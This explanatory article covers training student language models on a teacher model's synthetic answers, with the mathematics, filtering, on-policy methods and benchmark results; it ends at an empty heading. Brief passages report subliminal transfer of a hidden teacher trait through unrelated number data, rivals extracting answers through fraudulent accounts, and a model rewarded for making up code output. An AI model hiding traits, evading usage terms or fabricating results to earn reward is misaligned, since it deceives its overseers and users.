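# Transfer of Capabilities Between AI Models Through Synthetic Fine-Tuning Data

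## What does it mean to train one model on another's answers?

A language model can gain abilities by training on text that another language model wrote. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, the model that trains on it is called the student, and training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In the simplest case, the student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the replies, and trains the student further on the resulting prompt-response pairs, which are known as synthetic fine-tuning data. The developer needs only the teacher's replies, so the teacher can be a commercial service whose owner keeps its workings and training data private. A company that sells a model's answers may therefore also be letting customers copy some of the model's abilities into their own models.

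### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. The program handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training a model means adjusting its weights so that these probabilities change in a desired way.

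Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained Llama model that was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

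Much of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and answers, which raises the probability that it gives those answers to those prompts. Human experts can write the answers, but in distillation a teacher model generates them.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of copying answers it is given. A rule or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this method to mathematics and coding problems, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. One model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method only works if the model sometimes reaches a correct answer by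 itself, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

### One problem through the pipeline

School arithmetic is a convenient example of distillation because anyone can check the answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. She sells 24 in May, so the total is 72. Suppose a developer has a small model that fails on problems like this and access to a large one that usually solves them.

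The developer first chooses prompts, which may be written by people, as in the example of Natalia's clips, or by a model. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on choices of this kind. Among 21 sources of mathematics questions, the best one written by a model and the best one written by people produced students with nearly equal average scores on mathematics tests (58.8 and 58.5 points). Taking all the questions from one or two good sources worked better than spreading the same number over sixteen.

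Next the developer collects the teacher's answers. The prompt asks for the working as well as the final answer, because a bare "72" for Natalia's problem would give the student little to learn from. The step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace. A model picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield different solutions. One might find May's 24 and add it to 48, while another might multiply 48 by one and a half. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers per question. They also found that the best-scoring model is not always the best teacher. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than students trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on average.

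The next step is to discard bad answers. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) compared each of the teacher's final answers with the known correct answer and dropped the solutions that did not match, such as one that ends in 60. But they pointed out that a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning. A solution that swaps the months, with 48 clips in May and 24 in April, misreads the problem but still ends in 72, so it stays in the data.

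It is unclear how much filtering the answers matters. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of doing it, and none gave a significant improvement over keeping everything. The unfiltered set was twice as large, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but for mathematics, keeping a random half of the answers did at least as well as any deliberate filter that kept the same number. They left filtering out of their final recipe.

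The remaining steps are to fine-tune the student on the surviving pairs and test it on problems that were not in the training data, because a student that has trained on the problem about Natalia's clips might reproduce "72" from memory. Guha and colleagues therefore removed training examples that closely resembled their test questions, and held back some tests until all the design choices were final.

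Ho and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights as the teacher and one with 6.7 billion as the student. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from 5% to 33%, and to 53% when it trained on up to 64 different solutions per problem. The teacher scored 79%. On GSM8K, the same student rose only from about 2% to 7%, while the teacher scored 40%. A year later, *TinyGSM* (2023) described a student with only 1.3 billion weights whose GSM8K score rose from 44.6% to 68.2% after it trained on problems and solutions written entirely by GPT-3.5. These models are old, and the figures are useful mainly for showing how widely results from the same pipeline can vary.

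### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

"Distillation" originally meant training a small network to match a large network's whole set of output probabilities, which an outsider usually cannot do. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called these probabilities soft targets and wanted to use them to replace large, slow networks with small ones. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Soft targets are useful because a network that classifies images gives some probability to every wrong label as well as to the right one, and these small probabilities are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot.

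On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In a variant of the experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to underrate that digit, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's ratings of how much various 2s, 5s and 8s resembled them.

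A language model likewise assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one. When a teacher writes "48 / 2 = 24", the text shows only that it picked "24". The probabilities would also show how it rated "26", "12" and every other token. To train on them, a developer must run the teacher or use a service that reports them. Lambert notes that the two models must usually also divide text into tokens in the same way. A company that owns both models can easily meet these conditions, and distillation from probabilities is thriving at such companies. In a newer variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates each token of it. Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models whose developers have used recent methods in this family.

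A student can get much of the benefit from the teacher's text alone. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared two machine translation students, one trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word and the other trained on the teacher's finished translations as if a human had written them. The student trained only on the translations did better from English into German and about equally well from Thai into English. Kim and Rush had expected this method to look like a poor approximation, because for German and English the single translation they used for each sentence accounted on average for just 1.3% of the probability that the teacher spread over all possible translations. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

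Kim and Rush ran the teacher themselves to search for a translation to which it gave high probability, whereas a paying customer takes whatever answer comes back. Otherwise, their method is the same as in the arithmetic example. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers today fine-tune a student on a teacher's answers, they are doing sequence-level distillation.

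### From translation to chatbots

Between late 2022 and early 2023, researchers applied the same idea to general-purpose assistants. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 human-written tasks and prompted GPT-3 to generate similar ones with answers. They removed near-duplicates and malformed items, then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the remaining instructions, about 52,000 in all. On a test of unfamiliar tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, GPT-3 rose from 6.8 to 39.9. Because teacher and student were the same model, the gain cannot have come from a stronger model. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human labels scored 40.8. A reviewer judged only 58% of 200 answers sampled from the generated training data correct.

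Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a stronger teacher in this pipeline. They bought 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, for less than $100 more. In a blind comparison on requests such as writing emails, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher won 89 times. The judges were the five student authors, and the requests rewarded fluent, well-formed replies, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the two models were equally able. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca made things up more readily than its teacher. The project is stronger evidence that a university group could produce a passable imitation of a commercial assistant for under $600.

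Data sets have since grown enormously. Lambert puts Alpaca's at about 10 million tokens and the latest OpenThoughts set at about 10 billion.

### Ordinary uses, and what "closed" covers

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate and widely used method, and says leading AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. According to Lambert, some companies also train a large model purely for internal use, to generate training data for the models they sell. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and released them publicly. Guha and colleagues report that one of these was trained on 800,000 examples.

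Disputes arise when a model's owner has forbidden others to train on its answers. OpenAI's terms already barred using its models' answers to develop competing models when Taori and colleagues built Alpaca, which is one reason they restricted Alpaca to academic research. Anthropic has accused three rival laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers on a large scale.

How much an outsider can collect depends on what the owner releases. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further. Whoever has the weights can also compute every token probability and read every reasoning trace, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. A closed model runs on its company's own computers, and customers reach it only through a service. Its developer can withhold:

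- the weights, without which nobody else can run or directly modify the model;
- the token probabilities, which rules out the kind of distillation that Hinton and colleagues described;
- the full reasoning traces, in place of which most closed services now return only a summary, as Javaheri and colleagues report;
- the training data, along with the recipe for using them, which Guha and colleagues say no developer of a leading reasoning model has published in full.

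A developer can withhold everything about a model except its final answers, because without those it has no product. Outsiders can sometimes train a closed model, too. The student models that Ho and colleagues used were closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune them through its service without releasing the weights.

### Three things that "filter" can mean

In discussions of distillation, the word "filter" covers largely unrelated checks. A correctness filter, such as the comparison with 72, removes wrong answers to make the student better. It doesn't screen for subject matter, so a correct answer to a dangerous question passes.

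A filter for harmful content checks whether an answer could help someone do damage or is otherwise unacceptable. The owner of a teacher can place one between the model and its customers, and the developer of a student can run one over the collected data. Either filter would pass an answer about Natalia's clips whether it gave the total as 72 or 60. These filters also miss some harmful answers. Taori and colleagues put one on Alpaca's public demonstration, and later cited its inadequacies as one reason for taking the demonstration down.

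The remaining kind of filter removes any answer that mentions a particular trait of the teacher's, such as a preference or a habit. This filter matters because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title refers to a method of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources, describes the standard experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The continuations have no correct answer to check, contain nothing harmful and do not mention cats, yet students trained on them sometimes name the cat as their favourite animal.

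## How do prompts and answers change the student model?

In supervised fine-tuning the student does not write anything. The training program shows it a prompt x and the teacher's answer, a run of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. At each position the program reads off the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose. Training then tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

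L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T.

A token adds nothing to the sum if the student gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the student gave it a probability near 0. Because the token probabilities multiply along the answer, the loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the student would have written this exact answer. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

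### One step of training

In the solution about Natalia's clips, the teacher wrote "24" after "48 / 2 =". Suppose the student gives "24" a probability of 0.6, "26" a probability of 0.3 and "12" a probability of 0.1. The loss for this token is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats. The student computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the gradient of the loss pushes the score of the teacher's token up by one minus its probability, here 0.4. It pushes the other scores down by their own probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing the scores by exactly these amounts would raise the probability of "24" from 0.6 to about 0.74. If the student had already given "24" a probability of 0.99, the upward push would have been only 0.01, and the token would barely have changed the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company, describes the same rule, that the student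 moves toward each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token.

A real training step changes the scores only by changing the weights. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of answers, then moves every weight a very small distance in that direction. The setting that controls this distance was 0.00001 in the distillation experiments of Javaheri and colleagues. The same weights serve every prompt, so a step that makes "24" more likely also alters how the student halves other numbers, and possibly how it writes French. This sharing lets the student generalize, but it can also make it lose skills. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the company's internal documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell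 from 85% to 45%.

### What the steps add up to

A teacher could answer most prompts in an enormous number of ways, and the student sees one or a few of them. Javaheri and colleagues prove that this is enough on average. If the answers are ordinary random samples from the teacher, the expected gradient of the loss is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student:

KL(teacher‖student) = Σ teacher(y) × log [teacher(y) / student(y)], summed over all possible answers y.

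The divergence is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. Averaged over the teacher's samples, the loss equals this divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability. Training the student does not change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the average loss lowers the divergence. Training on the teacher's text alone is therefore a noisy version of the training that Hinton and colleagues did with full probabilities. This argument does not cover answers that somebody has searched for or selected. Kim and Rush, for example, trained their student to match a more concentrated version of the teacher.

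The noise alone can harm the model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, so the divergence and the expected gradient both started at zero. The model still got worse at following instructions at every learning rate large enough to be practical. They suggest this happened because each finite batch differs slightly from the model's overall distribution and moves the weights away from their starting values.

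### Two imperfect students

Suppose that a teacher solves a certain kind of problem by either of two sound methods, equally often, and never uses a wrong one. Two students imitate it imperfectly:

| | First sound method | Second sound method | Wrong method | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 nats |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.62 nats |

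For student A, each sound method contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), for a total of 0.22. For student B, the first method contributes −0.34 and the second contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or 1.96, for a total of 1.62. The wrong method adds nothing directly to either total because the teacher never uses it. It raises student A's total only by taking probability away from the sound methods. By this measure, A imitates the teacher much better than B does, even though A goes wrong on 20% of attempts and B on only 1%.

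Training of this kind is called mode-covering, a mode being a peak in a probability distribution. It penalizes a student heavily for missing anything the teacher does, and only lightly for doing things the teacher doesn't. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Minimizing the divergence from teacher to student stretches the curve to put some mass wherever the target has it. Minimizing the reverse divergence, from student to teacher, places the curve on one peak, so researchers call that direction mode-seeking. The reverse divergence averages over the student's own answers, so the heavy penalties fall on answers that the student gives and the teacher would not. In the example it is infinite for both students, since both sometimes use a method that the teacher never does. If the teacher used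 the wrong method once in a thousand times, the reverse divergence would be 0.88 for A and 0.64 for B, so B would have the better score.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) quantify the covering tendency in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. Once training has settled, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains between them, so a student that cannot match its teacher ends up underconfident. One consequence is that a model's entropy should equal its training loss. They tested this on the OLMo 2 family of open models, and it held closely after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Although a student's entropy is high relative to its teacher's, fine-tuning made the OLMo models less varied in absolute terms, because the fine-tuning answers are less varied than text from the internet. The choice of divergence direction matters little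 when a student starts close to its teacher and can match it, because both directions then give nearly the same training steps.

### Why reinforcement learning may follow

Reinforcement learning can correct Student A's fault. Rewarding right answers makes the wrong method less likely, and Student A already uses both sound methods often enough to be rewarded for them. Student B makes fewer errors, but it uses its second method only once in a hundred attempts, so it would seldom be rewarded on problems that only this method solves.

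Javaheri and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and a bonus for variety minimizes the reverse divergence to an ideal teacher. This teacher gives all correct answers the same high probability and all wrong ones the same low probability. Such reinforcement learning is therefore mode-seeking, whereas distillation is mode-covering. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.2% before training, 19.8% after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. Qwen2.5-3B started at 64.5%, and its three trained versions scored within two points of one another. However, distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct.

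Qwen2.5-Math-7B was an exception to this pattern, reaching 84.7% with distillation and only 79.3% with reinforcement learning. Before training, it usually answered by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. This often produced the right answer, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The teacher's answers contained no code, and training on them removed it.

### Small gains over many steps

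If a student model has a 90% chance of getting each step right and any error is fatal, it completes a 20-step solution about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long a task can be before the success rate drops to some level s. The length is roughly log s / log p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%.

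A test made of short questions can make a student look nearly equal to its teacher when it isn't. If the teacher gets 99.5% of steps right and the student 98%, they differ by 1.5 percentage points on a single step, but on a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row, the teacher would succeed 61% of the time and the student 13%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that most models do worse than the first assumption predicts. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first word, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Models apparently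 imitate the preceding text, including its mistakes. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did not show this effect.

### What a reasoning trace adds

An answer of "72" alone does not show how it was calculated. Both 48 plus half of 48 and 120 minus 48 equal 72, so a student could lower its loss by learning a wrong rule that happens to fit. A reasoning trace adds a loss term for each of its tokens and names the operations, which rules out most of the wrong explanations.

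Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, analyze how showing the intermediate steps affects the number of training examples a learner needs in an idealized setting. A hidden rule produces the next symbol from all the symbols before it, and runs T times. The learner must predict the last symbol for new inputs. If its training examples show the whole chain, the number it needs does not grow with T, provided the rules it chooses among are simple enough to be learnable for a single step. If the examples show only the last symbol, the number can grow at almost any rate up to direct proportion with T, depending on the kind of rule. For the worst kinds, a chain of a thousand steps requires on the order of a thousand times as many examples as a single step.

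The theorem assumes that the rule has no randomness and that the true rule is among those the learner can choose. A language model's trace fits these assumptions only loosely, since it includes rephrasings and abandoned attempts. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a measure of how much seeing the chain helps a learner tell the right rule from wrong ones. The benefit is large for some problems and small for others. In simulations on two simple families of rules, the number of examples needed closely matched the predictions. If a trace's steps don't help reveal the rule behind the answer, this account implies that the trace should teach little more than the answer alone.

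The student also learns from traces to write down its steps, which matters when it later works alone. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could do more than 100.

### Keeping only the correct answers

So far the student has copied the teacher's errors along with its correct answers. A developer who can check final answers can remove the wrong ones, so the training data can be more accurate than the teacher's average answer. Suppose the teacher uses each of two sound methods 35% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Once the developer discards the wrong answers, the two sound methods make up equal shares of the remaining data, as with the ideal teacher in the table. *DART-Math* (2024) calls this procedure rejection sampling, and fine-tuning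 on the result rejection tuning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states that the loss then moves the student toward the distribution of rewarded answers instead of the teacher's raw distribution.

Fine-tuning on correct answers is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows this by writing the student's chance of answering correctly as an average over stored answers. Each correct answer is weighted in proportion to u, the student's probability of giving it divided by the probability under the model that wrote the data. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the student's accuracy. Training can change only one part of this bound, the log-probability of the correct answers, so fine-tuning on those answers raises the bound. The bound is close to the student's true accuracy only while the student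 still resembles the model that wrote the data.

Student models can outscore the model that generated their training data. In a controlled experiment, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained new models from scratch on answers from a generator that scored no more than 66%. The new model scored 60.5% when trained on a single candidate answer per problem and 84.0% when trained on answers selected from 50 candidates per problem.

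The benefit of checking a teacher's answers depends on how many are wrong and on what else is lost when those are removed. If a teacher solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, the checked data contains nine solutions to the easy problem and one to the hard problem. A problem that the teacher never solves disappears from the data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) separates these effects in a simple linear model that trains on its own checked output. Checking changes the error in the answers that pass, how many pass, and which inputs they cover, so the benefit of lower error can be lost if too few answers remain or they cover the inputs poorly.

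That may be why Guha and colleagues saw no significant gain from filtering. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024) reported a similar result with Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher. Checking the teacher's answers to database questions against known solutions did not significantly improve results, even when the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size. The teacher had failed on about 10% of the instructions, so filtering removed few errors, and it also left fewer distinct questions in the data. Filtering helps more when the teacher is often wrong and the developer has the budget for many attempts.

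### When the student leaves the teacher's path

The student trains only on contexts that the teacher produced. Suppose the student, working alone, writes "48 / 2 = 26". The teacher never made that mistake, so no training answer shows whether to correct it or carry on and add 26 to 48. This problem is well known in research on imitation in robots and game players. In the worst case, a learner that errs with a small probability ε at each of T steps goes off course with a probability of about ε × T and may then do badly for all the remaining steps, so the total error grows with ε × T².

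Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, uses the same weights at every step, and receives a total score on a fixed scale, the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on length. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game support this. Their results on language generation were mostly consistent with it, though they describe them as more nuanced.

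The dispute depends on the first condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies students that cannot represent the teacher, and gives distillation from a powerful model into a weaker one as an example. Even if some setting of the student's weights would imitate the teacher well, next-token training can arrive at a setting whose error, measured as a squared distance between the student's and teacher's distributions, is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the answer. No other loss that adds up token by token avoids this in general. Developers should expect more trouble on long tasks when the student is much smaller than the teacher than when it is nearly as capable.

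On-policy distillation addresses the problem by letting the student make its own mistakes and having the teacher rate each token of its answer. Suppose the student gave "26" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001. The penalty is log(0.3/0.001), or 5.7 nats, and training makes "26" less likely in that position. If the student then writes "48 + 26 = 74", the "74" receives almost no penalty, since the teacher would have written the same after that mistake. In a real example from Thinking Machines, the penalties fell on the phrases that led to the student's error and not on its wrong final answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these single-token penalties average to the reverse divergence at each position, so the method is usually mode-seeking as well.

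Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the student a single score for each attempt, which doesn't show which step was wrong. In on-policy distillation, the teacher rates every token, which gives the student far more information and can save a lot of compute. Thinking Machines started with a student that had trained on teacher answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from the student's earlier progress, Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher answers would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute.

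The mode-seeking behaviour comes from the direction of the divergence, not from the student writing its own attempts. Zucchet and Linderman varied the direction and the text source separately, using small Qwen3 models and mathematics problems. The direction affected the student's entropy two to three times as strongly as the source did, and using the student's own attempts made the student slightly more varied.

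The standard form of the method needs token probabilities, which closed models usually don't provide. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the text from these models mixes a teacher's decisions with its style, so a small student trained on it has to learn both. One substitute for the missing probabilities, used by Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, is a second model that learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

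*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies an older imitation-learning algorithm to students that work as software agents, searching through files, editing code and running commands over many turns. On each turn either the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. Whoever acts, the teacher also writes what it would have done, and the student trains on those replies with the ordinary loss. Sharing turns addresses a weakness of on-policy distillation, in which the student's early attempts fail so soon that the teacher has little worth rating.

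They tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. A student with 8 billion weights solved 7.7% of them before training, 23.4% with supervised fine-tuning on successful teacher runs, 26.2% with on-policy distillation and 29.8% with the mixed method. A student with 4 billion weights started at 11.2% and reached 22.9%, 23.4% and 27.3% with the same three methods. Imitating the teacher by any of these methods gives most of the improvement. For the larger student, the mixed method's lead of 3.6 points over on-policy distillation is about 17 of the 466 problems in the test. That margin is modest, but the mixed method led at both sizes.

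Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student diverged from the teacher in situations the student had reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under the mixed method, it stayed near 0.10. Their teacher was an open-weight model, but the method uses only the teacher's text, so it would also work with a closed model. The developer would have to query the teacher on every turn of every training run, instead of buying a set of answers once.

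## How much of the teacher's ability does the student gain?

Suppose a student scores 20% on a test before training on a teacher's answers and 44% afterwards, while the teacher scores 80%. The student has gained 24 of a possible 60 points, or 40%. This share is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (after − before) / (teacher − before).

One measure of the student's gain is the share of the performance gap between student and teacher that training closed. This share is 0% if training changed nothing, 100% if the student caught up with the teacher, and negative if training made the student worse.

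The choice of test can inflate the share of the gap that the student appears to recover. Suppose the teacher scores 80% and training raises the student's score from 20% to 44%, which is 40% of the gap. If the student could already solve 40% of the problems but lost half of those marks by writing its answers in the wrong form, then 20 of the 24 points it gained came from fixing the format. Measured from 40%, it recovered only 10% of the gap. A narrow gap can also make a small gain look large. If the teacher scores 82% and the student goes from 80% to 81%, the student has recovered half of the gap, possibly by answering one more question correctly. The share recovered can also vary with the difficulty of the test. The GPT-3 student that Ho and colleagues trained on one solution per problem recovered 38% of the gap on simple arithmetic (MultiArith) but only about 13% on the harder GSM8K.

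### The first imitators of ChatGPT

Alpaca's near-tie with its teacher in 2023 encouraged the belief that anyone could copy a commercial model cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of publicly available ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on exam questions, factual questions and short programming problems, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

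The crowd workers were mostly seeing ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list 83% of the time, so by the formula above, the student recovered 97% of the gap in list-making.

On factual questions, how much the student gained depended on its training data. On Natural Questions, a test of facts covered in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and ChatGPT scored 31. After training on the general conversations, the student scored 15, a recovery of −45%. After training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test, it scored 27, a recovery of 64%. The starting model, teacher and test were the same both times.

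Neither figure measures knowledge alone. The test accepts only exact matches, so some of the rise to 27 may come from learning to give short answers. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the fall to 15 came partly from a mismatch between conversational training data and a test that expects short answers. They concluded that starting from a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and that broadly matching ChatGPT through imitation would take a data set closer in size to those used for pretraining. They had tried only simple ways of collecting data, and said that better ones might change the result.

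### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Two years later, distillation gave much better results. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) puts the split at about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, such as writing and role-play. The students had no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent, for a single attempt at each problem:

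| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
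| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

MATH-500 consists of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

The paper compares the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with the same students before training, so its scores give only an upper limit on how much of the gap to the teacher each student closed. Dividing a student's score by the teacher's gives the share it would have closed if it had started at zero, and any higher start makes the share smaller. On AIME, the upper limit is 91% for the 32-billion-parameter student and 36% for the smallest one. On GPQA, a model that guesses scores about 25%. Measured from that score, the same two students closed 80%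 and 19% of the gap.

The smallest student looks much closer to its teacher on MATH-500, where its score is 86% of the teacher's, but it gets six times as many problems wrong. The student beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both mathematics tests and earned a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests (954 against 717). But it got about half of Claude's score on GPQA Diamond and less than half on LiveCodeBench.

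The gap between student and teacher also depends on the number of attempts. When the 7-billion-weight student answered each AIME problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. Majority voting raised the teacher's score only from 79.8% to 86.7%. The student could often find the right answer, but much less reliably than the teacher.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Guha and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight student and got 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-AI had reported 49.1% for the same model. Their AIME results were closer, at 51.3% and 55.5%. The 16-point gap on GPQA Diamond is bigger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to training methods.

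### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The last row of the table comes from a test of whether a student can do as well without a teacher. DeepSeek-AI trained the base model of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science. The distilled version scored higher on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME and 2.7 on MATH-500.

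The comparison favours distillation partly because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had already gone through the expensive reinforcement learning it needed to produce good traces. If a developer can buy a teacher's answers, someone else bears the cost of that training. DeepSeek-AI concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

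Distilled students can also improve with further training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects results from other groups that applied reinforcement learning to the released students. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-weight student reached 43.1% and the 7-billion one 69.8%, while the 32-billion one matched the original teacher at 79.7%. These gains came from the students' own attempts, so they don't count as ability copied from the teacher. But distillation supplied the starting point, and a developer who wants a capable model may not care where the later gains came from.

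### What had changed since 2023

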